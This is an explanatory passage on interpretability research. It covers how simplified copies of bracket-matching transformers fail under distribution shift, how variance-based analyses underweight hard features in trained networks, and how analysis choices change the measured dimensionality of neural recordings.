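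where D is the maximum depth. The dot product of a query at depth d and a key at depth d′ is then the cosine of the difference between their angles, which is greatest when the depths are equal.

The two-dimensional code places the depths close together. For D = 10, depth 9 has an angle of 71.6° and depth 10 an angle of 78.7°, so a query at depth 10 has a dot product of 1 with a key at its own depth and 0.992 with a key at depth 9. The model must multiply these scores by about 300 for softmax to give the right key ten times the weight of its neighbour. More dimensions allow larger differences between depths, and a projection that removes some of those dimensions brings the depths closer together.

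Trained models don't have to use either encoding exactly, but in the companion study, Friedman and colleagues found that their models resembled the hand-written method. The second-layer head generally attended to the correct opener, and its keys and queries separated by depth when plotted on their first two singular vectors. From this plot, an analyst could reasonably conclude that the model computes the depth and matches it. The experiments with simplified copies tested whether the plotted dimensions carry enough information to do this.

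### Three ways to simplify and two ways to compare

Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries with SVD and with clustering, as described in the introduction to attention. Their third simplification, one-hot attention, needs no data. It gives a weight of one to the token with the highest attention score and zero to all the others. This matches a natural way of reading an attention map, noting only the brightest entry in each row.

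They compared each copy with the original at two points. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the copy's attention has moved. The original head's weights p form a probability distribution over the tokens, and the copy's weights q form another. If m is the average of p and q, then

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the two models' attention weights are identical and 1 when they attend to entirely different tokens. If the original gives 0.9 of its attention to one bracket and 0.1 to another, and the copy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.09.

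The same-prediction score is the percentage of closing brackets for which the original and the copy make the same top prediction. In this example, it would probably stay high despite the change in attention, because the same bracket still gets most of the weight. But it can fall sharply after a small change in attention if two brackets had nearly equal weights.

A copy that is more accurate than the original must disagree with it on some brackets. If the original predicts 75% of the brackets correctly and the copy 85%, they disagree on at least 10%. They can also disagree when their accuracy is equal, because they may fail on different brackets.

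### New structures and new depths

Friedman and colleagues projected the keys and queries from 32 dimensions onto four. On seen structures, this simplified copy had nearly 100% agreement with the original. Agreement was clearly lower on unseen structures, although the original could still match the brackets there. An analyst who tested the copy only on new sentences with familiar structures would have found no reason to keep more than four dimensions.

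The original model was also less accurate at greater depths. It predicted about 75% of the closing brackets correctly on the unseen-depth set, far above chance but well below its near-perfect accuracy on familiar depths. In the companion study's plots of a wider model, with 256 dimensions, the keys and queries for unfamiliar depths continued the pattern for familiar ones but were less clearly separated, which may explain the drop in accuracy.

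A copy with eight dimensions lost much of the ability that remained. At depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, the copy failed where the original succeeded. An explanation based on those eight dimensions would therefore have wrongly implied that the model had learned a method that works only for the depths in its training data.

When the copy makes errors, its attention still separates odd depths from even ones but no longer picks out the exact depth. At depth 11, for example, the copy can easily distinguish the correct opening bracket from the one at depth 10, but it has trouble distinguishing it from the one at depth 9. If the copy attends to the bracket at depth 9, which is also still open, it predicts the matching closing bracket. That prediction is wrong unless the brackets at depths 9 and 11 are of the same type.

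This pattern helps explain why the simplification looked so good on seen structures. In a sentence that never gets deeper than two levels, knowing whether the depth is odd or even is the same as knowing the depth. Only deeper sentences require the model to distinguish depths such as 9 and 11. The projection kept the dimensions with the most variance, which were enough to tell odd from even, but deleted the ones needed to tell 9 from 11.

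### When the copy is better than the original

The copy with one-hot attention failed in the opposite direction, predicting more brackets correctly on unseen depths than the original did. An analyst who used it to predict the original's behaviour would have missed some of the original's mistakes. Friedman and colleagues describe such copies as generalising "too well".

The narrow spacing between encoded depths suggests how this could happen. One-hot attention works as long as the right bracket has the highest score, whereas softmax attention works only if that score is much higher than the rest. Suppose the right bracket scores 3 and a hundred others score 0. One-hot attention gives the right bracket all the weight, while softmax gives it e³/(e³ + 100), or 17%, and spreads the other 83% over brackets that are irrelevant to the prediction.

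*Beyond Sparse Weights* (Yang and Li, 2026) analyses this situation in general and does not discuss bracket models. In its model, one token carries the relevant information, and the other tokens have random scores. As the relevant token's score rises, the token enters the top few before softmax gives it much weight. In that range, keeping only the highest-scoring tokens removes noise and gives a better answer on a retrieval task than full softmax does. Full softmax does better when the task is to average information from many tokens.

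The theory is plausible for the one-hot bracket copy, since matching a bracket is a retrieval task, but nobody has confirmed it there. When Yang and Li used the theory to predict which method would do better on realistic retrieval and aggregation tasks, the prediction failed, and the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. They also observed that models trained with sparse attention had an advantage on inputs 4 and 8 times longer than usual, but not at 16 or 32 times.

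### Java, other programming languages and SCAN

A bracket language is an unusual task, so Friedman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model of computer code. They trained a transformer to predict Java functions one character at a time, then tested it on functions in languages it had not seen. The simplified copies agreed with the original less often on the unseen languages than on new Java functions, and the size of the gap depended on the type of character that came next. An average over all characters therefore hides some of the failure, because it includes whitespace and the last letters of half-written words, which are often easy to guess from the few characters before them.

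One attention head that contributed to the gap helps the model copy. When part of a word appears for the second time, the head attends to the earlier occurrence, so the model can repeat what came next. This is useful in any programming language because programmers constantly reuse variable names. Simplifying the head reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages.

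The summary was already poor on Java, where a quarter of the predictions changed. But the further loss of up to 14 percentage points matters for interpretation, because we would expect a mechanism like copying to carry over to a new language. An analyst who relied on the simplified head could underestimate how general the mechanism is.

Friedman and colleagues also tested the Java model on functions with deeper nesting than those in training and found no gap. This is surprising because greater depth caused the most trouble in the bracket language. One possible reason is that every scored prediction in the bracket experiments depended on nesting depth, while most characters in a Java function don't, so losing track of the exact depth would change few predictions.

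Two further tests used SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a model must translate into sequences of actions. "Walk twice", for example, becomes two walking actions. In the "add jump" test, the training data contain "jump" only as a command by itself, while other verbs appear in longer commands. The model is then tested on phrases such as "jump twice". The simplified copies were as faithful on these new combinations as on familiar ones. They were slightly less faithful in the length test, which requires longer sequences of actions than any in training.

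A simplified copy can remain as faithful as before when the inputs shift to new combinations of familiar words or to more deeply nested code. The failures were larger when the new inputs required distinctions that had mattered little before, such as the difference between depths 9 and 11. However, this interpretation is based on only a handful of tasks, and it would not have let anyone predict that the copies would stay faithful on deeper Java functions.

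### Fitting data or deleted detail

The gaps could come from the data used to fit the simplification or from the simplification itself, two causes that Friedman and colleagues distinguish. The training sentences stop at depth 10, so the SVD and clustering are never fitted to activity that separates depth 11 from depth 9. But one-hot attention uses no fitting data and still differed from the original model at new depths. A simplification can therefore also fail because it removes detail that rarely affects the model's output on ordinary inputs but often does on harder ones.

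Refitting the components on deep sentences, the test from the theory of shifts A and B, could help to tell these causes apart. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), prompted by the bracket results, shows with a simple example how deleting detail can do harm. A copy of a network with only two principal components preserved the network's accuracy on an easy feature, but a copy needed at least four to do better than chance on a hard one.

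Nobody appears to have repeated the original comparison exactly. In the nearest follow-up, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer, one-head models on the same language of 20 bracket types and depth 10. They fitted probes, which are simple functions that estimate a quantity such as depth from the model's activity, instead of running the model on simplified keys and queries.

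In their main probe experiment, Sharma and colleagues fitted a depth probe to sentences no deeper than 4 and tested it on sentences that reached at least 8. The deeper sentences were new only to the probe, because the model had trained on depths up to 10. The model still predicted at least 99.4% of distant closing brackets correctly, so the probe's poor results on these sentences reflect a failure of the summary rather than the model. The correlation between the probe's estimates and the true depth fell from 0.67 on familiar sentences to 0.38 on the deeper ones, and R² fell from 0.44 to −1.00, which is worse than a constant guess.

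This is good evidence that the fitting data matter, since nothing else about the probe had changed. There is also some evidence that simplification deleted detail. A probe restricted to the first ten principal components had an R² of only 0.08 even on familiar sentences, so those components carried little usable information about depth.

It is less clear that the model relied on what the probe had found. When Sharma and colleagues deleted the depth directions from the model's running activity, accuracy hardly changed. When they blocked the second layer's attention from each closing position to the correct opener, accuracy on distant brackets fell by 97 percentage points in harder versions of the language, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection. Deleting the probe's directions from the queries and keys also reduced the attention on the correct opener by between 0.78 and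 0.89. Because the directions were necessary in the queries and keys but not in the running activity, a test of a summary needs to intervene on the part of the model that uses it, as Friedman and colleagues did when they simplified the keys and queries.

### Why one part cannot identify the algorithm

The copies were used to test the explanation that the model computes a bracket's depth and then matches that depth. So far, this explanation has come largely from looking at one attention head, which Wen and colleagues show is a risky way to identify how a bracket model works. They consider two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, and ask what the second layer must do to predict correctly in sentences of any length.

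Their argument starts from the fact that a matched pair of brackets has no effect on what may come next. Take an unfinished sentence and insert β copies of some matched pair. Let v be the second layer's attention output from the other tokens, before normalisation, and let s be the combined contribution of one inserted pair. The total is

v + βs

The model then rescales this vector to a standard length. If s is not zero, adding more pairs turns the rescaled vector toward s, and the information in v disappears. Because v contains the type of the unmatched opener, the model must eventually fail. A model that succeeds at every length therefore needs s = 0, which means that the contributions of the opening and closing brackets cancel. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition and prove that it is also sufficient if the rest of the model is suitable.

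Many attention patterns satisfy the condition, including one that gives every token the same weight. Wen and colleagues built models with this uniform attention and trained them to more than 99% accuracy. Their attention maps are blank, and their keys and queries could all be zero. Projecting the keys and queries onto two dimensions, or onto none, would produce a copy that agreed perfectly with the original under every distribution shift. But the copy would reveal nothing about how the model matches brackets, because the matching happens in the values and the feedforward networks.

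Ordinary training also produced a wide range of solutions. Wen and colleagues trained the same two-layer model from 40 random starting points on a small language with two bracket types and a depth of 4. Every model reached at least 97% accuracy. They measured the difference between two models' attention patterns by summing the squared differences between their entries. The average difference between trained models was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer by hand, which gave the models less freedom, the average fell to 0.24.

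Inspecting the weights doesn't solve the problem. Wen and colleagues prove that deleting some weights from a large enough random transformer can make it approximate any given smaller one. Two transformers can therefore compute different functions while having the same weight matrix in any one position the analyst chooses, so the analyst can't tell from any single matrix which function the model computes.

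These results concern what is possible, and readable attention was uncommon in Wen and colleagues' experiments. It seems to be usual in the larger language of 20 bracket types. Sharma and colleagues found that between 98% and 99.7% of the second layer's attention went to the correct opener in their main models, matching the pattern Friedman and colleagues had seen. But one of Sharma and colleagues' training runs reached similar accuracy with a different circuit, in which the first attention layer did the specialised work, so the right explanation for one network can be wrong for another with the same design and training data.

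Similar activity doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. In the companion study, Friedman and colleagues trained models of five widths, from 16 to 256 dimensions, with three random starting points each. They compared the keys and queries, which seemed central to the algorithm, across models of the same width. Their measure was centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when two networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways. The wider models had more similar keys and queries, but their predictions about brackets in unfamiliar sentences matched less often. The similarity of the second feedforward network's output followed the agreement between predictions more closely.

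A property of the whole computation can be more informative than a plot of one head. Wen and colleagues used the balance condition, which comes from a theory of what the task requires, to improve models on unfamiliar inputs. They added a training penalty that encouraged this condition by making a model's outputs change less when matched brackets came before a sentence. The models became better balanced and more accurate on sentences of 400 to 500 brackets, around 16 times the training length.

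### Larger models and whole circuits

The evidence from simplified copies comes from small transformers trained on narrow tasks, and the gaps between model and copy may be larger or smaller in models trained on far more varied data. Researchers have begun to identify bracket-matching mechanisms in larger models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) used interventions to identify a five-stage circuit for matching four types of bracket in Pythia-1B, a language model with 16 layers and eight attention heads per layer, trained on a broad mixture of text and code.

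Pythia-1B's predictions are much harder to score than those of a model trained only on brackets. It predicted the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time, and 77% of its errors were opening brackets, most of them legal continuations that the scoring didn't count. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first in 86% of cases. A simplified copy of such a model could disagree with it by choosing a different legal continuation, so the rate at which their predictions match would need more careful interpretation than it does for the small models.

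The other main limit is that Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time, whereas an explanation of a whole model simplifies many. If each of 16 simplifications independently changed 2% of the predictions, together they could change about 28%. The errors could also cancel, or another component could make up for a simplified one. Ji and colleagues note that removing a single component can miss a role that several share, so they also removed components in combination.

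Work on image models suggests that whole circuits can be fairly stable if the analyst selects for stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) compared the circuit for a class of object in ImageNet photographs with the circuit that the same method found in shifted sets of images. It measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The paper's own method leaves out components whose membership in the circuit is sensitive to the data, and its circuits overlapped more than those of standard methods across most of the shifts. On a set of anomalous images, however, both kinds of circuit varied a great deal. High overlap shows that the same components reappear, but it doesn't ensure that a simplified version of them would behave like the original.

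There is also evidence that an entire small transformer can have a short and faithful description. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates trained models into programs in a language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. The procedure removes parts of the program as long as its behaviour still matches the model's, and replaces learned components with simple operations where it can. It recovered simple algorithms from small models that had learned formal tasks and could handle longer inputs than those in training. The bracket copies failed because they had lost distinctions that the original model still used. A short program can avoid this if it contains the rule behind those distinctions, such as a count of the open brackets that keeps working at depth 11.

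## Networks trained on known features: variance is a poor guide to function

The bracket copies failed because a projection deleted low-variance directions that the models still used. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann studied why something a network needs might explain little of its variance. They chose what their networks had to compute, trained them until they made no mistakes, and measured how much of the variance in their activity each part of the task explained. The simple parts usually explained far more variance than the complicated ones, even after the networks had learned both perfectly.

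### An easy feature and a hard one

In the main experiment, each input was a list of zeros and ones, and the network was trained to compute two yes-or-no features of the list. The easy feature was the value of one entry. The hard feature was whether four other entries added up to an odd number, so changing any one of the four reversed the answer. The remaining entries were noise. The network had four hidden layers, the last with 64 units, and a separate output for each feature. After training, it computed both features correctly on lists that were not in the training data.

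To measure how strongly the last hidden layer represented a feature, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann used linear regression to predict each unit's activity from the feature's value. They then calculated the share of the layer's total variance that the predictions explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the experiments for neuroscientists, puts this share at over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

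The output can still use both features equally well. When a yes-or-no feature is true half the time, the variance it explains is the square of half the distance between the average activity patterns for "yes" and "no". If one feature explains ten times as much variance as another, its average patterns are therefore only about 3.2 times as far apart, and the readout can compensate by giving the lower-variance feature weights about 3.2 times as large. By the output-error formula, discarding a feature with small variance can still cause a large output error when its weights are large.

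Lampinen, Chan and Hermann confirmed that the network used both features by shifting its activity along the line between each feature's two average patterns. Shifts along the easy feature's line could reverse every answer about that feature without changing any about the hard one. Shifts along the hard feature's line did the opposite, unless they were extremely large. Smaller shifts could reverse the hard answers because the hard feature's two patterns were closer together.

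### What the standard analyses find

A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard feature, which appears in the third component. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks on the hard feature and two, three or four easy ones, the hard feature moved to the fourth, fifth or sixth component respectively. In a network that computes hundreds of features, a complicated one could appear far beyond the components that researchers usually plot. t-SNE, a nonlinear method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, showed the hard feature more clearly when there were few easy ones, but four easy features were enough to obscure it.

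Regression has the same weakness. Neuroscientists often score a model of a brain area by how much of the recorded variance it predicts. If the trained network were the brain area, a model containing only the easy feature would explain over half the variance, and one containing only the hard feature about 5%, though each would account for only one of the network's two answers. Recording single units wouldn't help much, because most of the units that carried information about the hard feature varied more with the easy one. An analyst who labelled units by their strongest response would label most of these "easy".

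Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares systems whose units don't correspond, such as a brain and a network. The analyst presents the same inputs to both and makes a table for each system of how different its activity patterns are for every pair of inputs. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables, so it is high when the pairs of inputs that produce similar activity in one system also do so in the other.

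Suppose a network represents an easy feature with a variance of 10 and an independent hard feature with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two activity patterns is 40 if the inputs differ only in the easy feature, 4 if they differ only in the hard one, 44 if they differ in both, and 0 if they differ in neither. If these four cases are equally common, the network's RSA score is 0.995 with a network that represents only the easy feature and 0.10 with one that represents only the hard feature.

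Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, had already found this pattern in trained networks. Networks trained to output both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled those trained to output only the easy one. Hermann and Lampinen also trained image networks to identify an object's shape, texture or colour. Two networks trained on shape had an average RSA score of 0.62, the same as two untrained networks. Two networks trained on texture, a harder task, scored only 0.41, so by this measure they were less alike than untrained networks.

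Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found an even more misleading case when they trained networks on various pairs of features. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. The pattern was much the same when they measured distances differently or used a rank correlation instead of the ordinary one.

Neuroscientists often judge models of the brain against a noise ceiling, the best score a model could be expected to reach, which they estimate by measuring how well one individual's activity predicts another's. If the networks trained on hard tasks were animals, a network that had learned only easy tasks would exceed this ceiling even though it couldn't do the hard tasks. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the activity individuals fail to predict in one another may be part of a computation that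 each represents in its own way, rather than noise.

### Why the hard feature gets less variance

The order in which the network learned the features explains part of the gap in variance. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, since a linear decoder could already read it from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The easy feature's variance then kept growing, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained the network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had more variance.

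A network can also compute a complicated function in several ways that produce different activity. The simplest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two hidden units are enough to compute it by either of these methods:

| Inputs | XOR | Method 1: "at least one", "both" | Method 2: "only the first", "only the second" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
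| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Under method 1 the output is the first unit minus the second, and under method 2 it is their sum. Method 1 gives the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same activity, while method 2 does so for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Neither method's activity can be computed from the other's, because each separates two inputs that the other does not. If RSA uses squared distances between the four patterns, two networks that use different methods have a score of −1, the lowest possible, although they compute the same function. By contrast, the natural ways of representing a linear feature are all linear transformations of one another.

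The hard feature in the main experiment depends on four inputs, which have 16 possible combinations. The network could compute this feature in different ways, so Lampinen, Chan and Hermann measured how much variance all 16 combinations explained together, which covers any method that uses only those four inputs. When the network learned both features at once, the easy feature still explained much more variance. The gap disappeared when they trained the network on the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more variance than the easy feature.

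Lampinen, Chan and Hermann also found that features present in 10% of the data explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. They suggest that the network learns rare features later because it gets less training on them. Part of the difference, though, follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature shifts activity by a fixed amount and is present in a fraction p of the inputs, its variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one.

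With some optimisation algorithms, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed or even reversed the gap, but only at the very end of training. The easy feature still dominated earlier, when the network could already compute the hard one fairly well. Deeper networks had larger gaps, and width made little difference. The gap persisted with dropout in transformers trained on letter sequences.

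The easiest feature to learn doesn't always account for the most variance. In a standard image network, colour was the easiest to learn and did account for the most. But in residual networks, whose layers add their outputs to their inputs, shape accounted for the most variance, although it was the slowest to learn. Adding distracting objects to the images shifted variance back towards colour and texture. An analyst therefore can't correct for this bias with a general rule, and the manipulations that removed it required retraining the network and knowing exactly which inputs the hard feature used.

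These were small networks trained on artificial data. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann cite a concurrent study by Fel and colleagues, in which networks trained on ordinary photographs also tended to learn simpler features first and rely on them more.

### The same function from almost any activity

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much hidden activity can vary while a network's function stays the same. They used a two-layer linear network, in which an input x produces hidden activity h = W₁x and output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. But the hidden activity changes from h to Qh, and Q can stretch one direction a hundredfold while shrinking another.

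Their main result covers all weights that achieve the lowest possible squared error on the training data, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. If the columns of X are the training inputs, the hidden activity is H = W₁X. HᵀH is then a table of how similar the hidden activity is for each pair of inputs, and RSA compares these tables across networks.

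- If nothing else restricts the weights, HᵀH depends on which solution the network has reached and can take almost any form. This is also true of least-squares solutions, which make ‖W₂W₁‖² as small as possible.
- If the weights also minimise ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the training data determine HᵀH completely, and the hidden activity can vary only by rotation or reflection. The same is true if they minimise ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², though the resulting table is generally a different one.

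Braun and colleagues then looked for pressures that would favour these more constrained solutions. Accuracy on new data does not favour them, and neither does resistance to noise in the inputs. Resistance to noise in the weights does. For suitably scaled noise, the expected error is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P

where P is the number of training examples and c is a constant. For example, a network with one hidden unit can multiply its input by 4 using weights of 2 and 2, or 1 and 4. A small random change in either weight reaches the output multiplied by the other weight. For an input of 1, the resulting error is proportional to 2² + 2² = 8 in the first network and 1² + 4² = 17 in the second.

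RSA therefore reliably indicates whether two networks compute the same function only when both have the same constrained type of solution. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's activity from another's, the scores depended more on the networks' types of solution than on whether they computed the same function.

A linear network can't compute an odd-or-even sum, so this theory can't explain the tenfold gap between the easy and hard features. But a nonlinear network's hidden activity can also change while its answers stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained one to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until its hidden activity for 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before.

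Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This seems to contradict Braun and colleagues, mostly because the two papers define their terms differently. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations similar if they contain the same information about the input, and functionally similar if ideal decoders could extract the same answers from both. Braun and colleagues compare the networks' actual outputs, which can differ even when the hidden activity is identical, because the output weights can differ. Both groups agree that networks can perform the same function with dissimilar representations.

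### Computing with encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case of the separation between activity and function. It lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer without decrypting anything.

A toy version needs only a secret odd number, such as 101. The holder of this number encrypts a 0 or a 1 by adding a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. For example, a 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and a second 1 might become 1 + 4 + 505 = 510. Anyone can add these codes to get 1,224. The holder then divides the sum by 101 and gets a remainder of 12. Because 12 is even, the XOR of the two original values is 0. Adding four codes in this way would compute the hard feature from the main experiment. The toy version works only while the remainders add up to less than 101, and it would be easy to break, but practical schemes can carry out much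 longer calculations securely.

Lampinen and colleagues use this example to show that a system can compute with a feature at every step even if no simple decoder can find it. A brain area may therefore use a feature that researchers fail to decode from it. But the example isn't evidence that brains or trained networks encode features this way. They note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that practical constraints may push learning systems towards simpler formats. In the two-feature network, the hard feature had to be decodable from the last hidden layer, because a linear readout had to recover it from there.

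### Better measures and causal tests

Whether these differences in variance are biases is debatable. A feature with more variance takes a larger disturbance to override and also influences later learning. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained new classifiers on a network's hidden activity, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were strong predictors, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection but reply that common analyses still lead to biased conclusions. An analyst who finds the easy feature may mistake this real part of the computation for all of it.

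Another objection is that the fault lies with the measures, and some are better than others. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random numbers and adjusted them until they scored highly against recordings from five experiments on monkeys. With centred kernel alignment and some forms of linear regression, even a score near the maximum did not guarantee that the artificial data contained the same task information as the recordings. With angular Procrustes, which rotates one dataset to match the other as closely as possible, the artificial data captured low-variance components at much lower scores. But a score above 0.5 might be enough for one dataset, while another required more than 0.8.

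A measure that ignored variance entirely would give equal weight to all 64 dimensions of the two-feature network's last hidden layer, though at most two can affect its answers because the network has only two outputs. Existing measures are also less varied than their number suggests. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) relates several of them to the average agreement between linear decoders over many possible tasks, and this average can be high even when the decoders agree poorly on the one task that matters.

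Causal tests give stronger evidence, as when Lampinen, Chan and Hermann reversed the network's answers. But researchers usually intervene on directions they have already found with PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test a low-variance feature. A strong intervention on one mechanism can also overwhelm a second that contributes to the same behaviour, making the first look like the only cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that interventions can move activity outside its natural range and trigger normally dormant behaviour.

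Lampinen and colleagues recommend characterising behaviour as completely as possible and testing which representations contribute to it. This would work for the two-feature network, because checking both outputs would show that the top components failed to control one of them. It is much harder for an animal, because nobody can list all of its behaviour.

### Why different systems often look alike

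If activity can vary so freely, it is surprising that independently trained networks often have representations similar to each other's and to those of brains. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. All these systems may strongly represent the same easy features, in which case we can learn little from the resemblance about what else they compute. More optimistically, the need for efficiency and the way systems learn may constrain them to a few workable solutions. Weight noise imposes one such constraint in Braun and colleagues' theory.

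The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that neural networks are converging on a shared model of reality, but researchers have begun to question how much they converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks wider or deeper can artificially raise their similarity scores. After correcting for this, they saw little convergence in overall geometry, though networks still agreed substantially on which inputs were close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also found weaker agreement when it required the similarities between inputs to match more closely. Even agreement on neighbours depends on how it is measured. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites work in which agreement between vision and language models dropped sharply on larger test sets unless the number of neighbours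 grew in proportion.

Close agreement between networks also doesn't mean that they have learned well. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) derives the correlation between the representations of two linear networks trained on separate noisy samples. If signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation is 0.17 with half as many training examples as input dimensions, 0.09 with 1.1 times as many, and 0.50 with twice as many. Adding data can therefore reduce agreement before increasing it. Umar and Laio also found that better generalisation did not always come with closer agreement, in both linear and nonlinear networks.

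### Low-dimensional layers that help a network generalise

In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (July 2026), Rajpal and Goodman investigated whether low-dimensional activity helps a network cope with new data, which is a separate question from whether an analyst's summary of the network holds on new data. They simulated systems with three variables, such as the chaotic Lorenz attractor, and used random projections to turn each into a noisy ten-dimensional signal. They then trained a network to predict the signal's next value. The network had 500 recurrent units with fixed connections, a trainable bottleneck layer and a linear readout.

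With the bottleneck, the network could predict signals from new projections and from three systems absent from its training data. Without it, the network learned the training signals but failed on both kinds of new signal. Prediction was best with a bottleneck of ten units, the number of input dimensions, and worse with three, the number of underlying variables. Activity in the ten-unit layer was still effectively three-dimensional.

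In their abstract, Rajpal and Goodman call the bottleneck necessary for this generalisation. But removing it also removes the only trained layer between the fixed units and the readout, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having few dimensions from the benefit of learning a representation at all. They leave open whether a network could generalise to new systems without a compressed representation. They also analysed recordings from eight rats learning a maze, but say that linking their measure to generalisation in animals will need further experiments.

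Even if low-dimensional layers help networks generalise, an analyst's low-dimensional summary of a network can still fail. A bottleneck is part of the network during training, so the readout learns to work with whatever passes through it. An analyst applies PCA after training, when the readout may already depend on the directions that PCA deletes. In the two-feature network, for example, the readout depended on the third component.

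## How analysis choices change the dimensionality of a neural recording

Before counting dimensions, a neuroscientist has to build the table of activity by choosing how long each time-step lasts, how much to smooth the activity and whether to average over trials. These choices can change the number of dimensions even when the animal and its behaviour stay the same.

### One recording with two interpretations

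Humphries illustrates the problem with a recording by Stringer and colleagues, who imaged about 10,000 neurons in a mouse's primary visual cortex for an hour or more while the animal moved spontaneously. They found that 128 components of reliably shared activity accounted for about 86% of the population's variance, and took this as evidence of a high-dimensional signal. Humphries replies that 128 is only about 1% of the possible dimensions, so the result could equally count as low-dimensional.

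The number 128 is also an upper limit on the intrinsic dimensionality, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe the activity on a possibly curved surface. The method was linear, so it counted flat dimensions, and the intrinsic dimensionality could be much lower. But 128 is a lower limit on the number of flat dimensions at the timescale of spikes. The microscope took only two frames a second, so each time-step lasted 500 milliseconds, which is very long compared with a spike. Shorter steps would probably have revealed more dimensions.

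### Time-steps, smoothing and averaging

Suppose one neuron always fires 200 milliseconds after another. If each row of the table covers 50 milliseconds, the two spikes never fall in the same row, so the neurons' columns look unrelated and need two dimensions. If each row covers one second, the spikes usually fall in the same row, so the columns are almost identical and one dimension is nearly enough.

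Humphries showed this effect in 95 neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*, recorded at the start of the motor pattern for an escape gallop. As the time-step grew longer, PCA needed fewer components to explain 80% or 90% of the variance. Humphries argues that the time-step can change this number by orders of magnitude, enough to support either the weak or the strong principle. Ideally, the step would match the speed at which the next stage of the nervous system reads the activity, but researchers rarely know that speed. Behaviour gives only an upper limit, since the step must be shorter than the changes in behaviour.

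Smoothing has a similar effect because it spreads each spike over a window of time, which makes neurons look more correlated. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* (2025) estimates the highest dimensionality an analysis can detect by dividing the task's duration by the width of the smoothing filter. The average gait cycle lasted 942 milliseconds and the filter was 128 milliseconds wide, so the limit was 7.4. The measured dimensionality was between 2 and 4. Halving the filter's width hardly changed these values, which suggests that smoothing had not made them low. Doubling the width lowered the limit to 3.7 and compressed the estimates.

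Averaging over trials changes what the dimensions describe. Humphries cites a study in which Lehky and colleagues used the mean response of each of 674 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, to each of 806 stimuli. Describing the neurons' shared responses required 7.9% of the possible dimensions. This percentage measures how varied the neurons' stimulus preferences are, but not how many dimensions their activity occupies from moment to moment. Averaging also assumes that the dimensions stay the same throughout the session, although learning and chemical signals in the brain can change how strongly neurons affect one another.

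### The choice of neurons, variance and brain state

Recording from a larger region tends to raise the dimensionality. Neighbouring neurons in visual cortex often respond to the same stimulus, so a small patch can look low-dimensional when the whole area is not. Identifying the strongest shared patterns takes less data. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* found that tens of neurons and hundreds of trials were enough in primary visual cortex.

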